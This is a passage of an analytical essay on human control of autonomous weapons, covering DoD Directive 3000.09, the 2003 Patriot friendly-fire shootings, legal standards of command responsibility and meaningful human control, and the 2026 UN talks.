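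- If a weapon uses artificial intelligence, its users must be able to disengage or deactivate it when it behaves in unintended ways.

The third requirement is the timing condition, expressed without a number of seconds. It does not apply to every autonomous weapon, because operator-supervised weapons are only one kind under the directive. An unsupervised torpedo can comply with the directive by ending its own attack when it reaches a limit, provided that its software detects the limit.

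Just Security warns that people routinely confuse "operator-supervised" with the directive's other categories, which can lead to dangerous mistakes in deployment. An officer who assumes that every autonomous weapon has an override might launch one that has none.

The directive counts a loss of intended function as a failure whatever the cause, including jamming, false signals, decoys, degraded communications and human error. It requires designers to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", but says this does not mean eliminating risk by never attacking. It gives no figure for an acceptable level.

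The 2023 directive also sets no default action for a weapon that loses its communications link. The first version (Department of Defense, 2012) required semi-autonomous weapons on crewless platforms not to select new targets by themselves if communications failed, but the 2023 version omits this requirement. The omission has a limited effect because a weapon intended to choose its own targets whenever the link drops would no longer fit the definition of semi-autonomous and would normally need senior approval. For weapons that are autonomous from the start, neither version specifies whether the weapon should return, loiter, continue or disarm.

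Under the directive, most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. It exempts, among others, operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target objects and not people. The exemption makes practical sense because such weapons have existed for decades and fire mainly at missiles and aircraft. But it relies on supervision when the supervisor has the least time to intervene. In 2003, supervision failed to prevent the Patriot air-defence system, a weapon of this type, from killing three allied airmen.

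### The Patriot shootings of 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Britain's Ministry of Defence published its board of inquiry's findings in 2004 in a *Military Aircraft Accident Summary*.

As the Tornado descended, the Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a missile that homes in on radars. The software's criteria for this class covered missiles from all over the world, and the board thought they should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq had. The Tornado did not reply to the electronic challenge that identifies friendly aircraft, probably because its identification equipment had lost power. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew knew less about the surrounding airspace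 than they should have.

The crew had about one minute to decide. They believed a missile was coming at them and fired in line with their rules for self-defence. The board noted that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that their training had not concentrated on recognising false alarms. It concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado because its flight path was changing.

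The crew had a minute, more than twice the 23 seconds in the worked example, so they had time for a veto. Correction failed at the second step, because nothing in front of them contradicted the label and they had been trained to accept it. More time would have helped mainly by letting them see from the aircraft's movement that the label was wrong.

Ten days later, on 2 April, a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. US Central Command's investigation found that the system had again misclassified a friendly aircraft as a missile, this time a ballistic one. Tighter criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles would therefore not have prevented White's death.

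The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and found, in a report summary published in 2005, that the system's operation was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. This approach suits a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot units. The result was a base-rate problem. The board estimated that friendly aircraft and Patriot units could have come into contact millions of times, so even a very rare error was likely to kill someone.

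The British board recommended narrower classification criteria and stronger rules of engagement. The Defense Science Board recommended better identification of friendly aircraft and a better shared picture of the airspace. It also recommended more involvement and control by operators, which would require new software, displays and training. Operator involvement matters most for correction, because an operator whose only task is to object to the machine needs some independent basis for objecting.

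CNAS correctly cites Patriot as a system that can return quickly to human control, but the crew that shot down the Tornado already had the final decision. CNAS also maintains that weapons with autonomous functions have been safe and reliable in combat for eight decades. That claim is too strong, given the three deaths from Patriot friendly fire.

### Correction after the mission

After-action review is a slower form of the same loop. Work's last principle requires commanders to act if they have evidence that a weapon is not performing as expected, and requires an investigation of every unintended attack on noncombatants. The possible causes he lists include bad design, inadequate testing, operator error, poor training, faulty intelligence and enemy hacking.

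Finding the cause is essential, because each one calls for a different correction.

| What went wrong | With a human unit | With an autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|
| It misidentified a target | Retrain the soldiers | Change the software or its data, and test it again |
| It ignored a limit | Discipline or remove the person responsible | Find the fault, and restrict or ground every copy |
| The enemy deceived it | Warn other units | Warn operators and change the software if possible |
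| The commander set poor limits | Retrain or relieve the commander | Do the same |

Investigators can interview a soldier who survives, but a loitering munition destroys itself and its memory when it attacks, so they have only what it transmitted beforehand. If the link was down, there may be no record. The 2023 directive requires technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit, but it does not specify that a record must survive the weapon.

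Punishing one soldier also deters others from doing the same, but grounding one drone does not change how other drones behave. A software fix, however, can reach every copy, whereas retraining a soldier improves only one unit. Until the fix is installed, every copy has the same fault. If the fault is in targeting software that several weapons use, grounding one type of drone won't remove it from the others. CSIS argues for treating that software, which combines sensor data and chooses targets, as a weapon system in its own right.

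The longer a flawed system stays in use while engineers fix it, the more harm it can do. Suppose 200 identical drones each fly one mission a day and meet 25 civilian vehicles per mission, and a flaw makes them attack 1 in 1,000 of those vehicles. The fleet makes 200 × 25 / 1,000 = 5 wrongful attacks a day. If the fix takes ten days and the drones keep flying, about 50 more attacks follow. Grounding the drones prevents these attacks but cancels 2,000 missions.

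A Department of Defense directive requires senior officials to verify, before they approve a weapon for fielding, that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Once the weapon is in service, changes must go through further testing to make sure they have not weakened critical safety features. Thorough testing takes time, so it conflicts with the need for fast corrections. In an urgent case, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review, including the check on reprogramming, but not the directive's separate testing rules.

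Under the directive, changes to how a system moves between operating states, such as searching, tracking or returning, may require a new operational test of the whole system, because adding even one state can create many new transitions. A weapon with 10 states has up to 10 × 9 = 90 possible transitions. An eleventh state raises the maximum to 110, so testers may have 20 more to consider.

AI that writes code could shorten repairs. Under Pentagon rules that took effect on 8 September 2026, developers must treat AI-generated code as unverified, and a person must review and approve AI-generated changes to functions critical to safety or security (MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*). Developers must also record which models, versions and significant datasets they used. Investigators can use these records, in place of a soldier's training file, to find out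 what changed before a weapon began to go wrong.

Stopping, redirecting or recalling a system depends on someone noticing a problem. The directive requires a monitoring system to be in place before senior officials approve a weapon for fielding, and monitoring afterwards to show when changed conditions call for new tests. The government auditors' survey of ten Pentagon AI projects suggested that practice may be looser. Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. KJZZ reports that the office that helps teach the department's responsible-AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026.

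Retraining a soldier usually ends with an exercise that lets an instructor check whether the soldier has learned the lesson. An equivalent test for the faulty drones would need about 3,000 encounters without an error to make testers reasonably sure that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000. The fleet would meet that many vehicles in less than a day of normal flying, but they would be carrying civilians, so testers have to stage the encounters on a range or in simulation before the drones fly armed again.

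## When a commander counts as being in control, in law and policy

If a drone attacks a bus, investigators have to decide whether the drone's commander was in control of it. Governments, lawyers and military theorists disagree about what control means, and a commander who meets one standard can fail another.

### Command responsibility

International criminal law already has a test of control for commanders of people. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a court can hold commanders liable for their subordinates' crimes even if they neither ordered nor wanted them. In *Command Responsibility* (2021), Miller, a US Army lawyer, finds the doctrine in the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions and in the statutes of the international criminal courts. Besides the crime itself, a prosecutor generally has to prove four things:

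- *A superior and a subordinate.* The accused had authority over whoever committed the crime. The doctrine covers every level from a front-line officer to a commander-in-chief, and civilian leaders too.
- *Effective control.* The superior had the material ability to prevent or punish the crime. A general whose troops have stopped obeying may have lost it, while a militia leader with no official rank may have it.
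- *Knowledge.* The superior knew about the crime or should have known. Commanders have to seek out information that is reasonably available, and can't hide behind assurances they had reason to doubt.
- *Failure to act.* The superior did not take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent, report or punish the crime.

The test involves both senses of control, because a commander must get orders to the troops to prevent a crime and get reports back to know about it. But a commander who lacks reports is not excused if a reasonable effort would have produced them.

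Commanders can also be directly responsible for their own acts. A colonel who orders a captain to shell a crowded market commits a crime by giving the order. If the captain shells the market unprompted, and the colonel finds out and does nothing, the colonel is liable through command responsibility.

Neither command responsibility nor direct responsibility fits an autonomous weapon that attacks a civilian market by mistake. Command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate, and a machine can't commit one because it has no criminal intent and no legal duties. Nor can it be punished. The doctrine still applies to human subordinates, so a colonel may be liable if a captain under their command deliberately launches an autonomous weapon at civilians. Direct responsibility covers whoever launched the weapon, but usually only if that person meant to hit civilians or expected excessive harm.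 Miller compares the mistaken attack to a satellite-guided bomb that veers off course. If the commander and pilot reasonably relied on the guidance, the deaths are tragic but probably don't violate the law.

### Responsible command as a model

Miller does not treat the machine as a legal subordinate. He starts from the commander's duties and works out what a weapon must allow the commander to do. Commanders answer for whole operations without pulling every trigger, so he argues that they need not control every shot an autonomous weapon fires. They must, however, be able to:

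- understand what the weapon can and can't do, and explain this to their forces;
- limit at least when and where it operates;
- investigate why it did something unexpected.

He calls this meaningful human control. His example is a weapon that hunts tanks and mistakes civilian vehicles for them slightly more often than a person would. The commander could restrict it to stretches of road far from any town, at hours with little traffic, and set up roadblocks to keep civilians out. That would free her attack helicopters for the towns, where pilots are better at telling fighters from civilians. To use the weapon nearer a town, she might have to mark hospitals and crowded districts as areas it may not fire on. If that was not enough, a person would have to supervise it or approve its targets.

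Jamming could then cut the supervisor off. Miller wants the commander to decide beforehand what the weapon does in that case. The weapon may continue attacking only if the attack would be lawful without supervision.

The amount of control needed therefore depends on the surroundings and the weapon's error rate. Miller thinks minimal controls might be enough for a weapon that made far fewer mistakes than people, and that choosing such a weapon might even count as a precaution to protect civilians.

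Miller also answers an objection he finds in the work of the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof. A commander might test the weapon, limit it sensibly and use it as intended, but it might still do something nobody could have foreseen, and nobody would be liable. Miller replies that this can happen only the first time. Afterwards the commander has to report the incident, have it investigated and act on the result, and she may be criminally liable if she keeps using the weapon without doing so.

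The strength of this reply depends on what counts as the same failure. In the Patriot shootings of 2003, the system misidentified the British aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the American one as a ballistic missile, so each was arguably the first failure of its kind. But if the failure is defined as misidentifying friendly aircraft as missiles, the second was foreseeable. Miller's model works only if investigators and courts define failures broadly enough.

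It also requires investigators to find the cause. Miller accepts that this may be impossible with much current AI, and says commanders may have to severely restrict such weapons or give them up unless people can review the systems' decisions.

### Meaningful human control

Many governments and campaigners want a binding requirement of meaningful human control, often in a stronger sense than Miller's. Their best argument is that a lawful target can stop being one, as when a soldier is wounded or surrenders. In WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026), Georgia Haines, a Red Cross legal adviser, is concerned that autonomous weapons can't read the signals in a situation as a person can.

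The first Additional Protocol also requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. But if no person can see the target, no one can notice that either condition has been met.

The main objection is that the phrase is vague. The US delegation at the UN talks said it "obscures rather than clarifies the genuine challenges". As Miller points out, one government could take it to mean direct control of everything the weapon does, and another that the weapon follows the commander's intent.

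According to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the delegate of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) said that people must control a weapon's *effects* in the circumstances of a specific attack, but that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon. Controlling the effects means being able to anticipate, direct and limit them. The ICRC also wants autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. This would exclude a school that enemy troops are using as a headquarters, because the troops may have left by the time the weapon arrives.

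This version deals fairly well with the objection that it is vague. But it might also allow a weapon that nobody can recall, which supporters of a right to intervene may not want.

### Appropriate levels of human judgment

The American standard comes from Directive 3000.09, which requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an article from the Lieber Institute at West Point, explains the reasoning. Weapons and missions vary too much for a single threshold. A system that defends against drone attacks may need less real-time human input than a loitering munition over a city. The United States also argues that existing law requires human judgment in telling civilians from combatants, weighing the expected harm and taking precautions.

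Critics can reply that a standard without a minimum may come to require almost nothing under pressure. The Lieber Institute discusses Lavender, an Israeli system that generated tens of thousands of potential human targets in Gaza from October 2023. Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, and about 10 percent of the targets were reportedly errors. At those rates, one officer could approve 180 targets in an hour, of which about 18 would be errors.

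The article acknowledges that Israeli systems and rules differ from American ones. Lavender is also an awkward example for those who want a person to approve every attack, because officers did approve each one but lacked the time to exercise judgment. The article recommends a minimum review procedure, which would address that problem directly but which the word "appropriate" does not require.

### Existing law and the user's will

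Cherry and Johnson argue that commanders do not need a new standard, because the law binds the people who use a weapon whatever technology it contains, and the ordinary targeting process already requires them to carry out the legal checks before launch. They add that a new rule might prohibit an autonomous weapon even when it would do less harm than the alternatives.

Russia takes a similar position. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that, at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, the Russian delegate saw no convincing case for new restrictions. He agreed that human control matters but wanted each state to choose what form that control takes.

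The targeting process relies on people to reconsider when the facts change, and nobody can do that for a weapon out of contact. Cherry and Johnson could answer that the law requires only feasible precautions, and that a commander can allow for the time out of contact by approving a smaller area or a shorter flight. That is a good answer for a careful commander, but it leaves each government to decide how long a weapon may stay out of contact. Austria warned the same meeting that many different national interpretations could undermine the law.

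According to a related argument, a weapon can carry out its user's will even without a human in the loop. An archer can't call back an arrow, for example, but the arrow still does what the archer intended. The US delegation made a similar argument in 2019, saying that the key issue was whether "machines help effectuate the intention of commanders and the operators of weapon systems".

An archer chooses a particular person to shoot, but the user of an autonomous weapon may choose only a description, such as "air-defence radar", and leave the software to identify what fits it. If the software selects a weather radar, the attack goes against the user's will. Those who see the weapon as an extension of its user's will can reply that people also act on general intentions. A sergeant may order a sentry to fire on any vehicle that drives through a roadblock, without knowing which vehicle that will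 be. So the weapon extends its user's will only as far as it selects what the user would have chosen on seeing the same scene. Tests can provide evidence of that, but someone having pressed the launch button does not show it.

### Command in place of control

In Devitt's version of meaningful human command, people do their work before the mission, by preparing an advance control directive. For a weapon that nobody will be able to stop, this is more honest than giving an operator a veto they can't use in time.

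One objection is that a signed document might protect the commander more than it protects civilians. She would answer that it protects civilians more, because it names the people responsible and lets an investigator ask each of them what they knew. In practice, that depends on who reads the document after something goes wrong.

Hepworth and colleagues use the same phrase for something closer to mission command. This is attractive because armies already know how to hold officers responsible for delegated tasks. But delegation among people relies on a shared understanding of purpose, which a machine may lack. Hepworth and colleagues reply that reliable behaviour within limits is enough. That could be true of a supply vehicle on a known route, but the vehicle in their story went past its limit as soon as the radio failed.

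### DiNapoli's case against the loop

In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) argues that the Pentagon should stop asking whether a human is in or on the loop. Like Miller, he is a US Army lawyer who supports meaningful human control.

He finds four faults in the idea of the loop. People can draw the loop wherever they like. The idea sets no standard for how good the human involvement has to be. It leaves out the work done before the last step and encourages policymakers to add a person there. It is also a poor description of how people and machines work together.

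His example of the first fault is adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The driver is in the loop if the loop means driving the car, but on it, watching the system work, if the loop means only keeping the right distance. The driver does the same thing in both cases. The US Air Force's planned "loyal wingman" drones, which carry out tasks given by a pilot in another aircraft, raise the same problem. That pilot is in the loop, on it or outside it, depending on where the loop starts.

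DiNapoli would instead look at how much control people keep over the whole process of developing, selecting and attacking targets. Engineers, testers, planners and operators can each exercise part of that control at a different stage. He thinks the Pentagon already applies meaningful human control in practice, but in a disjointed way.

The American complaint about vagueness applies here too, because "meaningful", like "in the loop", has no built-in threshold. DiNapoli offers a baseline test, but it does not bind the governments that have argued over the word for years. Spreading control over so many people also risks leaving none of them in control at the moment of attack.

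The Patriot shootings lend his view some support. The crew that fired at the British Tornado were in the loop, but their software and training had largely determined their decision, and a rule about who presses the button would not have changed that.

### Before launch or during the mission

The table compares what the standards demand of the command functions. The entry for Ireland concerns a proposal it made at the UN talks.

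| Standard | Before launch: planning, resources, assessment | During the mission: assessment, supervision, correction |
|---|---|---|
| Miller | Know the error rate; limit time and area | Supervise only where the surroundings require it |
| Ireland's proposal | Judge whether the attack will be lawful | Keep the capacity to act on that judgment |
| ICRC | Anticipate the effects; limit targets, time, area and number of attacks | Control the effects, but not necessarily the weapon |
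| United States | Judgment suited to the weapon and mission | Varies; operators must be able to override some types |
| Cherry and Johnson | The normal targeting process | Reconsider if new information arrives and the link works |
| Devitt | Simulated missions and a written directive | Nothing while the system is out of contact |
| Hepworth and colleagues | Give an intent and limits | Answer the machine when it reports a problem |
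| DiNapoli | Control at each stage of development and targeting | Depends on the system as a whole |

Hardly anyone defends launching an autonomous weapon without knowing what it does or limiting where it goes. The main disagreement is over whether control exercised before launch can replace the ability to intervene afterwards.

In the United Nations debate of late summer 2026, states disagreed openly about whether people must be able to act on their judgment while a weapon is operating, or whether judgment exercised beforehand is enough. Ireland wanted people to "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" throughout a system's operation. Singapore objected that this seemed to require constant human control, which it said would contradict autonomy and be impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Israel said that people could exercise judgment through design,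 settings, mission planning and the decision to activate a weapon. Britain similarly said that human judgments take effect through limits on the weapon and on where and how a force uses it.

Singapore's example is sound for air defence, but it does not resolve the question for other weapons. A gun that stops a missile has only a few seconds to act and a narrow class of targets. When a munition searches for an hour, circumstances have plenty of time to change, and its users have chosen to send it beyond radio range.

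A commander also needs radio capacity to exercise a right to intervene, so a strict rule would limit a unit to flying as many munitions at a time as it could watch.

### A loitering munition out of contact for an hour

Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition to attack air-defence radars in an area of 25 square kilometres. It has one warhead, and jamming will cut off communication with it for an hour. Before launch, the staff checks that there are no civilians near the known radars. Twenty minutes into the flight, several families fleeing the fighting stop beside one of these radars. The commander learns of this from another drone but cannot contact the munition, which attacks the radar and kills some of the families.

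Command responsibility does not apply to the munition's attack, because no subordinate has committed a crime. To decide direct responsibility, a court would look at what the commander expected at launch, and would probably find no crime if the check was careful and the area was normally empty. This changes if the commander sends another munition there the next day without checking again, because by then the danger is known.

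The other standards differ mainly in how they treat the surroundings. None of their supporters has judged this exact case, so the verdicts in the table are inferences.

| Standard | In open desert | Beside a town |
|---|---|---|
| Miller | Passes if tests show that it recognises radars reliably | Probably fails unless it stops attacking when cut off |
| Ireland's proposal | Fails on Singapore's reading | Fails on Singapore's reading |
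| ICRC | May pass, since radars are military by nature and the area is small | Probably fails, because nobody can anticipate who will be there |
| United States | Can pass after the required reviews | Harder to justify, but no fixed rule excludes it |
| Cherry and Johnson | Passes if the approval allows for the whole hour | Depends on the harm expected at launch |
| Devitt | Passes with a well-tested directive | Doubtful, because the directive has too much to foresee |
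| Hepworth and colleagues | Passes within set limits | Passes only if it can recognise the families and hold fire |

DiNapoli's standard cannot be applied quickly, because it depends on how people developed the target list, tested the software and chose the hour. The commander's will better explains what went wrong, because the commander wanted the radar destroyed but presumably did not want the families beside it harmed.

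The length of the flight matters a great deal. If the chance that civilians arrive near a target is *q* in any minute, the chance that they arrive at some point in a flight of *t* minutes is

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*t*</sup>

Suppose *q* is 0.5% beside a town and 0.05% in the desert.

| | 60 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Beside a town | 26% | 7% |
| Open desert | 3% | 0.7% |

If the munition has an unreliable link, so that an operator's veto succeeds 55% of the time, as in the earlier jamming example, the chance that civilians arrive and nobody can call off the attack falls from 26% to about 12% for the hour-long flight beside the town. For the 15-minute flight with no link at all, the chance is only 7%. The figures for *q* are invented, and a short flight will find fewer radars. But the example shows that a tight time limit can protect civilians better than an unreliable veto, and that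 an hour beside a town is too long to rely on a check made before launch.

A commander can rely on limits set in advance instead of intervening during the flight when the facts behind the approval are likely to hold until the flight ends. This condition is much easier to meet in a desert or at sea than where people live.

### The UN talks in 2026

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. A group of government experts has worked on these weapons under the treaty since 2017.

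The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft of 18 December 2025, stated that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to make sure that the use and effects of such weapons comply with international law. It listed five measures that states should take:

- keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, in which a person assesses the legal obligations;
- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks;
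- prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission settings without human intervention, including by learning as it goes;
- make sure that people can deactivate it in time "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself;
- confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

The "and/or" in the fourth measure left the main dispute open. A munition with a timer and no radio link would satisfy it, and so would one that an operator could switch off at any moment.

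In March 2026, according to the Lieber Institute, more than 70 states supported a binding standard of human control. The US delegation refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

At the next session, from 31 August to 4 September, the chair reversed the phrase to "control and human judgment". Israel's delegate welcomed the change because the old wording encouraged people to read it as ongoing human control over the system. Greece preferred the old wording but could accept the new one, since the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Türkiye stated for the record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control, according to the United Nations transcript.

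The chair also explained that the group understood its definition of an autonomous weapon to depend on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended it for. The definition includes systems, such as the radar-hunting munition, that find their own targets within a category. A particular enemy formation that people have picked out does not count as a category.

The experts adopted their report by consensus. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomes the report's statement that human control and judgment are required to comply with the law, but calls the text significantly watered down. Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to provisions that had wide support. The final version drops references to ethical considerations, design and development, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.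 Explainability and traceability matter a good deal for Miller's model, because investigators need them to find out why a weapon attacked the wrong target.

In October, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the treaty's members to negotiate additional rules. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, according to allAfrica's *Africa Cannot Afford to Delay Regulating Autonomous Weapons*.

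The treaty's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva the following month. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, and that about 100 states supported adopting binding rules fairly soon. The United States had proposed a five-year timetable for drafting non-binding guidelines.

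The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. Government experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should be a binding protocol (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

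Both reactions are reasonable. The talks now have a mandate to write an instrument, after more than a decade without one. But it creates no obligation for any commander before 2028 at the earliest, and any country that dislikes the result can still block it.

### US policy on human judgment

The US standard is still "appropriate levels of human judgment", since the 2023 directive appears to remain in force. According to the Lieber Institute's article, this means in practice that commanders and operators can understand, intervene in and override a weapon's functions when necessary. That interpretation goes further than the directive, which requires an override during the attack only for operator-supervised weapons. The directive separately requires that users be able to deactivate an AI weapon that behaves in unintended ways. This is hard to reconcile with the loitering munition's operating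 for an hour without contact, unless a built-in timer counts as a means of deactivation.

The same standard has come up in the Pentagon's dealings with AI companies. In a dispute with Anthropic, the department resisted contract terms that would have added restrictions on fully autonomous weapons, and insisted on access to the company's models for "any lawful use". Its later agreement with OpenAI referred to existing policy requirements for human control. Such a contract gives commanders no firmer limit than the policy does, and a revised directive could change what the contract requires without renegotiation.
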